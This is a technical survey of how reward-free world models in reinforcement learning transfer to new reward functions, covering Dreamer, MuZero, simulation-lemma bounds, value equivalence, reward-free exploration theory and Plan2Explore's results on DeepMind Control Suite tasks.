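# Transfer of reward-free world models to new tasks and reward functions

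## What it means to reuse a world model for a new reward

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an agent's actions, usually in a compressed internal state. The agent may be a robot, a simulated body or a program that plays a video game, and the predictions let it try out actions without carrying them out. World models are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to act from a numerical reward. Researchers have used them mainly to reduce the amount of interaction needed with the real environment, but they may also transfer to new tasks. A drawer slides the same way whether or not the agent is rewarded for opening it, so a model that has learned how the drawer slides should also be useful for later tasks.

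Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, states the usual claim that once an agent has learned how its environment evolves, it can take on a new goal or reward without relearning the dynamics. The survey *World Models* (2026) agrees "in principle" and adds that model-free policies, which choose actions without an explicit predictive model, are more tightly coupled to the reward they learned from. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, observe that the internal representations of current neural world models generally stay tied to the training task. These views are compatible because dynamics are by definition independent of reward, yet a network trained on one task may still store them in a form specific to that task.

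The definition comes from the Markov decision process, the standard formal description of a sequential decision problem. Take a robot arm at a desk with a drawer and a wooden block. The state $s$ lists the arm's joint angles and velocities, how far out the drawer is and where the block lies, and an action $a$ is a set of motor commands. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each possible next state $s'$. The reward $r(s, a)$ is a number that somebody attaches to what happens, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ chooses the actions, and its value in a state is the discounted reward it can expect from there on:

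$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

Suppose the arm's owner first wants the drawer open, so $r$ is 1 whenever the drawer is more than 20 cm out and 0 otherwise. Then the owner wants the block lifted, so $r$ becomes 1 whenever the block is 10 cm above the desk. Friction, gravity and the motors stay the same, but the values and the best actions change. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) models this as a family of decision processes that share states, actions, dynamics, starting states and discount factor and differ only in $r$. In principle, an agent that kept a good estimate of $p$ has everything except the new reward, while one that kept only a policy for the drawer has little it can reuse. Retargeting a world model means using it for the new reward without relearning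 $p$.

### The parts of a world model and two ways to act with one

A robot has no direct access to the state. It gets camera images and joint readings, and a latent world model has to build a state of its own from them. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, described the third version of Dreamer, an agent whose model has all the usual parts:

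$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

$$\hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t), \qquad \hat r_t \sim p(\hat r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The recurrent state $h_t$ summarizes the past. The encoder $q$ turns the current image $x_t$ and $h_t$ into a compact code $z_t$, and the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the latent state. The latent dynamics predict the code from $h_t$ alone, so the model can run for many steps without new images. A decoder reconstructs the image $\hat x_t$ from the latent state, and a reward predictor outputs $\hat r_t$. Oh treats the decoder as optional, since an agent can plan without generating images.

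Of these parts, only the reward predictor outputs the task's reward, so a new task needs a new reward predictor. Other parts may also have to change, depending partly on how the agent chooses its actions.

An agent can reuse a world model for a new reward by planning at decision time. From its current latent state, it simulates several candidate action sequences with the latent dynamics and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again when the next image arrives. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes this method under its engineering name, model predictive control. In its basic form, the planner needs no retraining once it has the new reward. MuZero, the game-playing agent introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and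 colleagues, 2019), instead plans by tree search, with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. Its search relies on learned estimates of promising moves and long-run value, which are specific to the old reward, as is its reward predictor.

Dreamer trains its policy on imagined 16-step latent trajectories, which its world model generates from stored observations. A critic network estimates the reward beyond those 16 steps, and an actor network learns to choose actions with higher estimated returns. In the environment, the actor picks actions directly, without lookahead. Giving such an agent a new reward function means training a new reward predictor, critic and actor, which takes computing time but no robot time.

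The agent looks for high reward inside the model, so it will find the model's mistakes along with real opportunities. Oh notes that modelling errors can accumulate over imagined trajectories and bias decisions. A new reward can make a previously harmless error matter. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that a block sticks to the outside of the gripper, the error does no harm while the agent opens drawers. Once the agent is rewarded for lifting the block, exploiting that error becomes the easiest way to get a high predicted score.

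### What the training signal leaves in the latent state

Reusing a world model also depends on what information its encoder and latent dynamics have kept. A latent state holds whatever helped reduce the training loss, and researchers use three main training signals, alone or combined.

Reconstruction is the oldest and most conservative training objective. If the decoder has to redraw the image, the latent state must represent the block even when the only task so far involved the drawer. Schrittwieser and colleagues objected that such models use most of their capacity on potentially irrelevant detail, which in a cluttered office would include the reflections on the window.

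A second signal is the model's own next latent state, which it learns to predict instead of images. Zhu points out that this has a degenerate solution, in which an encoder maps every history to the same constant, making the next latent state perfectly predictable but giving the agent no information. Practitioners therefore add a safeguard against collapse, such as a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution. Prediction error can also be a misleading measure of quality. Experiments with the planning method *VPFlow* (2026) compared latent prediction with value prediction on goal-reaching data and found that lower latent error went with worse planning. On one image-based block task, the latent error fell to nearly zero and the agent never reached the goal. The architecture had no explicit protection against collapse, so this is evidence only about unprotected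 latent prediction.

MuZero uses the third signal. Its training loss covers only reward, value and policy, and Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the hidden state need not match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. Such decision-focused models keep what matters for the given tasks, an aim formalized as value equivalence. This is an advantage on those tasks but a worry for transfer. A model trained only on the drawer gets no training signal to encode where the block is, and if the latent state omits that position, no reward predictor fitted later can recover it.

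Some world models are trained partly on reward. *TD-MPC2* (2023), an agent for continuous control, combines latent prediction with reward and value prediction and has no decoder. Dreamer reconstructs images but also predicts reward, and both losses shape the same latent state. A strictly reward-free model is trained without reward from any task. Tamassia and colleagues propose a compromise in which the reward predictor takes only a structured, symbolic part of the latent state as input, so that a new reward defined on the same symbols has a stable representation to use.

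### How researchers test transfer

In the most generous zero-shot test, the experimenters supply the new reward as a function. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this procedure for Plan2Explore, an agent that explores without a task. The program uses the function to label every step of the stored experience with a reward, which is called reward relabelling, and fits a reward predictor to those labels. It then trains a new actor and critic in imagination, with no further steps in the environment before the test. The supplied function can use information that the agent doesn't observe. In one test task, a simulated cheetah had to run backward, and the reward was computed from its velocity, although the agent saw only 64 by 64 pixel images. A simulator can report the velocity, but for a real arm whose reward depended on the height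 of a block, somebody would have to measure that height throughout the stored recordings or label them by hand.

A goal image asks less of the experimenter. The agent encodes a picture of the lifted block as $z_g$ and, in Zhu's formulation, searches for the actions that bring the predicted latent state closest to it after $H$ steps:

$$\min_{a_t, \dots, a_{t+H-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{dist}(z_{t+H}, z_g)\right]$$

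Specifying a task with a goal image requires no reward predictor, but distances in the latent space must reflect how far the agent is from the goal. It also limits which tasks can be specified, because an image can show where a block should end up but not "keep running as fast as possible". Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) similarly say in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* that methods built around goal states cannot handle dense rewards, which score the agent at every step.

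Some zero-shot tests supply no task information beyond the agent's observations. The agent uses the policy or planner it already has, and a good score means that the new task resembled an old one or that the observations revealed the task. Whether they reveal it depends on the test's set-up. *METTA* (2026), a study of agents that adapt within a few episodes, describes the convention on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The tests with many task families, ML10 and ML45, include the goal's coordinates in the agent's observations. The single-family test, ML1, omits them, so the agent has to find the goal by interaction over several episodes, which is no longer zero-shot.

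Fine-tuning explicitly allows that interaction. Sekar and colleagues gave their agent 1,000 episodes of exploration without reward, then 100 to 150 episodes with the task's reward. At 1,000 steps per episode, the agent has up to 150,000 steps to collect the experience needed for the new task. The world model can also improve during those steps, so the final score doesn't measure the original model alone.

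A score of 800 therefore means something different in each test. If the agent was given the reward function, the stored data and the model were enough to reach that score once every recorded step had a graded reward. If the agent was fine-tuned, the score may depend heavily on the last hundred episodes. If the agent was given a goal image, the score may depend as much on the distance measure as on the dynamics.

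The term "zero-shot" adds to the confusion because papers define it differently. Tamassia and colleagues, like Sekar and colleagues, use it for adaptation without further interaction, which allows hours of policy training after the reward is given. Touati and colleagues reserve it for agents that act well immediately, with no planning, learning or fine-tuning, so a world model does not qualify under their definition. They study zero-shot policy methods, which learn policies for a whole family of rewards in advance and pick one at test time. Di Ventura and colleagues also rule out planning, which they say creates behaviours that the learned representation did not already contain. Their strictest proposed standard requires that the computation needed to extract a policy not grow with the number of policies stored.

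In all these tests, experimenters train the agent, stop, and change the task. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, want agents to acquire knowledge before any reward makes it useful and apply it later in the same uninterrupted run, with no resets and no signal that the task has changed. This is one of ten properties they list, and they know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten.

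### What can change, and what to compare with

The argument for reuse covers new tasks that differ from the old ones only in their reward. A new task can also take the agent outside the coverage of its data, meaning the states and actions that its training experience includes. A change of reward is enough to cause this. An arm trained almost entirely on the drawer has hardly touched the block, so its model's predictions about lifting are unreliable even though the dynamics are the same. The dynamics may also change, through a heavier block, a different gripper or a rearranged desk, and then the stored $p$ is wrong to some degree whatever the reward.

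Two simulated test beds recur in this research, and they combine these changes differently. The *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) pairs simulated bodies with tasks. For example, the walker's "stand", "walk" and "run" tasks share one body and its physics and differ mainly in reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and episodes last 1,000 steps, so scores range from 0 to 1,000.

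*Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 manipulation tasks for a single robot arm, which are diverse but share enough structure for transfer to be possible. To test transfer to new tasks, agents train on 10 or 45 of them and are then tested on 5 others, with mean success rate as the score. According to *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025), both dynamics and reward may differ between tasks. Failure on the new tasks is therefore not, by itself, evidence against reusing a world model for a new reward.

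A score on a new task is evidence of transfer only when compared with the scores of other agents. Comparison with an agent that starts from scratch and gets the same amount of task interaction shows whether pretraining helped. An agent trained on the target reward throughout shows what score was attainable. Sekar and colleagues used Dreamer with rewards for this second comparison, but such an agent also gathers its own data, so a gap between the two agents reflects the quality of both the model and the data. Touati and colleagues avoided this problem by training the rewarded agent on the same stored data, labelled with the task's reward, and by repeating the test on data from several exploration methods.

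Comparing against a world model trained on random actions shows whether the exploration strategy mattered. A model-free agent with the same pretraining data shows whether predicting the dynamics mattered, but researchers omit this comparison more readily than the others. Sekar and colleagues, for example, rebuilt the rival methods on top of Dreamer, which made the comparison of exploration methods fair but revealed little about what the world model itself contributed.

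Results copied from earlier papers are a poor substitute for rerunning these baselines. Meta-World's reward functions changed at some point without documentation, and McLean and colleagues measured the effect on methods that train and test on the same ten tasks. PaCo, one of these methods, had a published success rate of 85.4%, but McLean and colleagues' implementation reached 73.6% with the newer rewards and 26.2% with the older ones.

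## Theory: what a model must contain to serve any reward

An exact model of the dynamics would serve any reward, but learned models are approximate and usually more accurate in some parts of the environment than in others. The theory therefore covers how accurate a model must be to support an arbitrary reward, and how much it can leave out when its designers know the reward in advance.

### How prediction errors become value errors

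The standard result on accuracy is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It compares a policy's value in the environment with the same policy's value in the model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within total-variation distance $e$ of the true one. Total-variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With $e = 0.001$, the model never misjudges the chance of any next-step event by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every state $s$,

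$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\hat V^\pi$ is the value in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original form, which has a further term for errors in the predicted reward. That term vanishes if the experimenter supplies the new reward as an exact function. The right-hand side then depends on the reward only through its range, so one guarantee about the dynamics covers every reward between 0 and 1. This is the precise version of the claim that a world model can be reused.

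In the proof, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) writes the value difference as a discounted sum of one-step errors along the policy's real trajectory. At each step, the model puts at most $e$ of the probability on the wrong next states. A wrong next state can change the future reward by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible value, so one step's error changes the value by at most $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. The same error can recur at every later step, so summing over all steps with discounting multiplies this bound by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

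With $\gamma = 0.99$, values run from 0 to 100. An error of $e = 0.001$ gives a bound of $0.99 \times 0.001 / 0.01^2 = 9.9$, so a model that is almost perfect at each step can still give a policy's value wrong by about a tenth of the range. At $e = 0.01$ the bound is 99, which is nearly useless.

Lobel and Parr showed that some of this pessimism comes from the proof, which lets the model misplace the same probability again at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. Their corrected bound is

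$$\left|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)\right| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

and it gives 9.0 and about 50 for the two cases. Nobody can improve it further without extra assumptions, because a simple example reaches it exactly. In the real environment the agent sits in a state that pays 1 forever, while in the model it slips with probability $e$ per step into a state that pays nothing. Planning can double the loss, since the model may overrate the policy that the agent picks and underrate the best one. For $e = 0.001$, the agent could give up as much as 18 points out of 100.

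Real models often do better than the worst case, because an agent choosing between two policies needs to know only which is better, and errors that affect both equally cancel. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this with a frozen model and 45 policies on each of two Control Suite tasks, cheetah-run and walker-walk, using the tasks' own rewards. They measured agreement between the model's ranking and the real one with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.96 on cheetah-run and 0.80 on walker-walk.

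Then they further trained ten policies per task inside the frozen model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker. The best of the 45 policies had scored about 116 and 171 on these tasks, respectively. The model was good at ranking policies produced by other algorithms but bad for improving them. Retargeting requires improving policies inside the model, since nobody has a policy for the new reward yet.

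### Why accuracy everywhere is the hard part

The lemma's most demanding condition is that the model be accurate for every state and action. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that averages the error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. This is much easier to satisfy for a fixed policy, because errors in states and actions it never visits don't matter. But a new reward calls for a new policy, which may visit the states and actions where the model is wrong.

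Suppose that 99.8% of the robot arm's recorded steps involve the drawer, where the model is perfect, and the other 0.2% involve the block, where the total-variation error is 0.5. The average error over the recordings is 0.001, and a test on held-out recordings from the same source would not reveal a problem. The model's forecast is accurate for a policy that opens the drawer. For a policy that handles the block at every step, the error is 0.5 each time, and even Lobel and Parr's bound allows the policy's value to be off by 98 out of 100. Average prediction error therefore reveals little about transfer unless one knows where the data came from.

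One common remedy is to run the model only briefly, starting from states the agent has visited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes MBPO, a 2019 method that does this. In the original tests, imagined trajectories of roughly 5 to 15 steps usually gave the best returns, and trajectories much longer than 25 steps were too inaccurate to help. Short runs limit how far errors can build up, but the method still depends on coverage because the starting states come from the old data.

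### Exploring before anyone has chosen the reward

If coverage is the bottleneck, how much experience does an agent need to cover an environment for every reward at once? Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues answered this for environments with a finite number of states in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In their setting, the agent first explores for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one designed to expose the gaps in its data, and must compute a nearly optimal policy without further interaction.

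For each state and time step, their algorithm defines a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then runs an ordinary reinforcement learning method on this reward. This produces a collection of policies, each good at reaching a particular state. The agent then runs policies drawn at random from the collection and records the transitions. It estimates the dynamics by counting how often each action led from one state to another. Once the reward is given, any standard planner can use these estimates to find a policy.

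Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues prove that the agent can ignore these states. If no policy reaches a state with probability above one in a million, even a large reward there adds almost nothing to any policy's expected reward. The model therefore needs to be accurate only where some policy can go with non-negligible probability. Their proof guarantees that, for every policy and every reward function, the value in the estimated model is close to the true value, although individual predictions for hard-to-reach states may be badly wrong.

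The number of episodes needed depends on the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$, the number of steps per episode $H$ and the largest shortfall $\epsilon$ from the optimal value that the designer will accept. Ignoring logarithmic factors and lower-order terms, the algorithm needs about $H^5 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least on the order of $H^2 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Learning for one reward known from the start takes about $H^2 S A/\epsilon^2$, so preparing for every reward takes at least roughly $S$ times as many episodes.

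The extra factor arises because an agent that must serve all rewards needs to know the whole distribution over as many as $S$ next states for each state and action, whereas one known reward requires only a single number, the expected value of what comes next. The lower-bound proof uses an environment in which an action leads to one of many end states with nearly equal probabilities. The later reward can assign high values to any combination of those end states, so the agent must learn all the small differences between the probabilities.

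Later work narrowed the gap in $H$ but left the factor of $S$. According to *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026), the best bound is now about $H^3 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$. If the worst-case bounds are a fair guide, exploring once for all rewards in an environment with 1,000 states would take roughly as much data as learning 1,000 separate tasks from scratch.

The agent needs much less exploration if the guarantee has to hold only for a reward that was fixed before exploration and hidden from the agent until afterwards. Jin and colleagues had left this case open. *Improved Bounds* shows that the exploration required is $H^3 S A/\epsilon^2$, which matches the lower bound for finding the best policy for a single task. Not knowing the reward during exploration therefore adds almost nothing to the exploration needed in the worst case, and the large increase comes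 from guaranteeing good results for all rewards simultaneously. Most reuse of world models looks more like the fixed-reward case, since the owner of a robot arm doesn't choose tasks by looking for gaps in its recorded data. An engineer who keeps revising the reward after watching the agent fail is closer to the all-rewards case, and Jin and colleagues give this kind of trial and error as a reason for wanting the stronger guarantee.

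### What a model may leave out

Designers who know the reward in advance can ask for much less. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a model with limited capacity should get right only what the planner will use. Many planners use a model through its Bellman operator, which takes a provisional estimate $v$ of how good each state is and refines it by looking one step ahead:

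$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Applying the operator repeatedly leads to the true value $V^\pi$. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if their operators give the same result for every policy in $\Pi$ and every function in $\mathcal{V}$. A planner that uses only those policies and functions computes the same results with either model.

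The true dynamics always belong to the set of admissible models. Adding a policy or a function can only remove candidates, and once the sets include all policies and all functions, the true model is the only one left. Grimm and colleagues also bounded how fast this happens when the reward is known and the state space is finite. With $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the admissible transition tables form a set of dimension at most

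$$S\,(SA - mk)$$

which reaches zero when $m = A$ and $k = S$. As many independent functions as there are states thus fix the dynamics completely, provided that the policies between them try every action.

Equivalence extends automatically to linear combinations of the functions in $\mathcal{V}$, which is useful for transfer. If the new value functions that arise in planning for a new reward are linear combinations of the old ones, the old model handles them correctly. Otherwise, its training does not guarantee that it will. Training on more varied rewards is one way to make such cases less common.

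Leaving out details that a known task doesn't need can improve performance on that task. Grimm and colleagues collected data with random actions in small environments and fitted models of restricted capacity to it, using either maximum likelihood, which tries to predict every transition, or value equivalence. Policies from the value-equivalent models scored higher in almost every comparison, especially when capacity was tight. A maximum-likelihood model has to compromise across all possible uses, so it may fail on a particular task that another model of the same size could handle.

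*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the condition further. A properly value-equivalent model only has to give each policy in the set its correct long-run value. Even when the set includes every policy, many wrong models can meet this condition, and all of them yield optimal plans for the reward in question. In one experiment with a grid of four rooms, such a model let the agent move diagonally, which the real environment forbids, but its errors cancelled out so that every policy still had the right value for that reward. The errors would generally not cancel for a reward that ranks the squares differently. Even a change in the agent's attitude to risk can make such a model inadequate. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that proper value equivalence is enough for optimal planning only when the agent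 cares about average reward alone.

MuZero's training imposes a still weaker requirement on the model. Grimm and colleagues suggested in 2020 that it might cover enough policies and functions for planning. Their 2021 analysis, which simplifies the algorithm somewhat, shows that minimizing its loss also minimizes a proper value-equivalence error, but only for the agent's current policy. The guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, note that dynamics learned this way depend on the policy, whereas real dynamics do not. Rawat concludes that training a model purely on value targets does nothing to keep it accurate once the policy drifts, and a new reward moves the policy much further than ordinary training does.

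When the model is stochastic, the loss can also be lower for a wrong model than for a correct one. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. MuZero-style training draws a predicted next state from the model, draws a real one from the data and penalizes the squared difference in value. With a correct model, the two states differ half the time, and the average loss is 50. A model that always predicts some state worth 5 has a loss of 25, even if that state can never follow the action.

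Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, proved that this bias persists even when the data cover the environment adequately. Subtracting the variance of its predictions corrects the model's training. They also proved that a deterministic model can be enough to predict one-step values correctly in a stochastic environment, which supports MuZero's original design. This result helps little with a new reward, since a state chosen because it is worth 5 under the old reward could have any value under the new one.

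### A lamp that the old task never needed

A small example illustrates the difference. An agent is on the left or right side of a room, and a lamp in the room is on or off, so there are four states. One action moves the agent to the other side, and the other toggles the lamp. The agent's side and the lamp's setting both start at random with even odds, and the discount factor is 0.9.

Under the old reward, the agent earns 1 for each step it begins on the right. The best policy moves if the agent is on the left and toggles the lamp if it is on the right, because toggling is the only way to stay put. Starting on the right earns $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and starting on the left earns 9, for an average of 9.5. The agent toggles the lamp at nearly every step, but its model can omit the lamp because position alone determines the reward and the best action.

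Now the reward changes to 1 for each step that begins with the lamp on. With the full model, an agent that finds the lamp on moves back and forth to leave it on and earns 10. An agent that finds the lamp off toggles it in the first step, which earns nothing, and then earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 9. The average is again 9.5. The lamp starts on half the time, and no pattern of toggling based on position alone changes those odds, so an agent that sees only its position expects 0.5 per step and 5 in total.

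The position-only model predicts the next position perfectly, so $e = 0$ and the simulation lemma's bound on the value error is zero. That bound doesn't apply to the lamp reward, because the lemma covers only rewards that are functions of the model's state.

A model can also include the lamp but predict its behavior wrongly. Grimm et al. (2021) point out that a model may assign arbitrary dynamics to features that don't affect the values of the policies in question. Suppose it predicts, wrongly, that moving switches the lamp and that toggling leaves it unchanged. An agent that finds the lamp on will toggle it to keep it on, which turns it off. It will then move back and forth, trying to switch the lamp on again. It earns 1 if the lamp starts on and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5, which is far worse than ignoring the lamp.

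| What the model contains | Earned under the old reward (right side) | Earned under the new reward (lamp on) |
|---|---|---|
| Position and the lamp's true dynamics | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Position only | 9.5 | 5 |
| Position and wrong lamp dynamics | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Whether a model can drop or distort the lamp's state depends on which policies the training includes. For example, a policy that moves when the lamp is on and toggles when it is off, starting on the right, earns 5.3 under the old reward if the lamp is on and 5.7 if it is off. A model that had to predict this policy's value would have to represent the lamp's state. An agent may well try such policies early in training. As the agent settles on the best policy for the old reward, which ignores the lamp, the model no longer needs to represent the lamp's state.

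With more rewards, the model again has to capture more of the environment. The transition table here has 24 free numbers. If the policies try both actions, the 2020 bound leaves at most 16 undetermined after two independent functions, 8 after three and none after four. Value functions for rewards that depend on the lamp would supply some of the additional functions needed.

### What remains open

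Most of these results concern models that are exactly equivalent or environments small enough to list state by state. In their 2021 paper, Grimm and colleagues listed the role of approximation and performance guarantees for arbitrary sets of policies and functions as unsolved problems. In practice, training does not achieve exact equivalence or cover every policy. If a model is roughly right about the values of a few hundred policies under one reward, there is no general formula for the loss on another reward.

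The exploration bounds have a similar limit, because they grow with the number of states. A robot arm with seven joints, each described by ten coarse positions, has ten million states even without a drawer or a block to manipulate, and the square of ten million is a hundred trillion. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) calls such bounds potentially unacceptable in practice and looks for guarantees in environments with a simple linear structure. Neural networks that process camera images rely on similarities between states that neither kind of analysis describes well. They may therefore need far less data than the bounds suggest, but they come with no guarantee about states they have not seen.

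Total-variation distance is also a poor measure for continuous movements. A model that assigns all its probability to a position one millimetre from the block's true position has the maximum error of 1, even though its prediction is excellent for most tasks. Lobel and Parr mention an alternative analysis that assumes smooth dynamics, which is reasonable for a sliding drawer but doubtful at the moment a gripper either catches or misses the block.

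The largest gap in the theory is that it does not establish what trained networks actually keep. Value equivalence describes what a model may discard, but a network might keep the lamp anyway, because its encoder has spare capacity or because the lamp helped to predict values early in training. Reward-free training may also lose the lamp. If the lamp covers two of the 4,096 pixels in a small image, it adds little to the reconstruction loss, and a decoder with limited capacity may omit it. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the discardable information a network loses, and researchers have studied this partly by testing MuZero's learned model.

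## Zero-shot experiments: exploring without rewards, then adding one

Jin and colleagues' exploration algorithm works through an environment one state at a time, which is impossible for an agent that gets only camera images. Also in 2020, Sekar and colleagues built Plan2Explore, which needs no list of states and instead heads for situations its world model cannot yet predict with confidence.

Gathering data before choosing a task was not new. Meinert and colleagues describe an early system in which a recurrent model learned from randomly chosen actions before a small controller learned the task. But random actions leave large gaps in the data. A simulated cheetah that moves its joints at random never gets up to speed, so its data contain no fast running.

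### How Plan2Explore explores

The world model is that of the first version of Dreamer, which has the same main parts as the third. Alongside this model, Sekar and colleagues train an ensemble of five small networks. Each takes the current latent state and an action and predicts the 1,024 features that the encoder will extract from the next image. The networks start from different random weights and see the stored data in a different order, so they tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. The variance of their predictions, called latent disagreement, is the agent's only reward while it explores:

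$$D(\ell_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\mu_k(\ell_t, a_t) - \bar\mu(\ell_t, a_t)\right)^2$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the latent state, $\mu_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, $\bar\mu$ is the average prediction and $K = 5$. If the networks predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for one feature after an action the agent has hardly tried, the variance is 0.025. Once the agent has tried the action many times, the predictions might be 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31, with a variance of 0.00005. The reward for that action is then almost zero, so the agent explores elsewhere.

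Sekar and colleagues relate this reward to the theory of experimental design, in which the best experiment is the one expected to teach the experimenter most. They treat the parameters $w$ of the ideal predictor as unknown. The expected information gain of an action is the amount that the next image's features $u_{t+1}$ would reveal about $w$:

$$I(u_{t+1}; w \mid \ell_t, a_t) = H(u_{t+1} \mid \ell_t, a_t) - H(u_{t+1} \mid w, \ell_t, a_t)$$

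The entropy $H(u_{t+1} \mid \ell_t, a_t)$ measures all the uncertainty about the next features. Subtracting $H(u_{t+1} \mid w, \ell_t, a_t)$ removes the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew $w$, which leaves the uncertainty that more data can reduce. Because every network predicts a Gaussian distribution with the same fixed variance, the subtracted term is constant, and the agent only has to maximize the entropy of a mixture of five Gaussians. That entropy has no closed-form expression, so Sekar and colleagues use the spread of the five means. This spread, called disagreement, approximates information gain and concerns only the average outcome of an action.

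Removing the irreducible randomness keeps the agent from getting stuck on noise. A robot rewarded for prediction errors could watch television static forever, because static never becomes predictable. But the five networks would all learn to predict the same average grey, so their disagreement would fall towards zero.

An actor and a critic learn to maximize disagreement along imagined trajectories, just as Dreamer's learn to maximize task reward. The agent can therefore seek out situations it has never visited but where the model predicts that the networks will disagree. It acts, stores the new episodes, retrains the model and the ensemble, and repeats. Sekar and colleagues compared this with a variant that could predict only one step beyond its stored experience. With that variant's data, the cheetah later scored 9 out of 1,000 at running, against 784 with Plan2Explore's data. On a task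 that required swinging up a pendulum, the scores were 1 and 793, respectively.

Once the experimenters supply a reward function, the agent adapts by relabelling its stored experience with rewards and training again in imagination. This training starts from states in the stored experience, so a good zero-shot score is evidence of good data as well as a good model.

### Scores on 20 control tasks

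The main test covered 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with images as the only input and three random seeds. Plan2Explore explored for 3.5 million steps, or 3,500 episodes, before training a task policy. For comparison, a Dreamer agent trained for the same number of steps on each task with that task's reward. Sekar and colleagues also collected data with random actions and with Curiosity, an agent that sought prediction error. The scores below are zero-shot, except for Dreamer's.

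| Task | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random actions | Dreamer with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 829 |
| Hopper hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Walker walk | 911 | 889 | 766 | 966 |
| Walker stand | 331 | 459 | 302 | 656 |
| Finger turn, hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Reacher, hard | 67 | 124 | 4 | 438 |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |
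| Average of all 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |

Although no task guided its exploration, Plan2Explore reached on average 81% of the score of Dreamer, which was trained with rewards. But random actions were enough to reach 49%, so some of these tasks need little exploration. Plan2Explore closed 63% of the gap between the random-action score and Dreamer's. The evidence for Plan2Explore is strongest on the cheetah and pendulum tasks, where random data were almost useless and it came close to Dreamer.

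Plan2Explore beat Dreamer on two tasks, hopper hop and finger spin, though random data did slightly better still on finger spin. Random data also scored higher than Plan2Explore on three other tasks, and Curiosity did so on eight of the 20. Plan2Explore's largest shortfall was on quadruped walk, where it had a fifth of Dreamer's score. In the hard reacher task, an arm has to put its tip on a small target. An agent exploring for novelty has no reason to stay on the target, so the stored data probably contained few rewarded steps to learn from.

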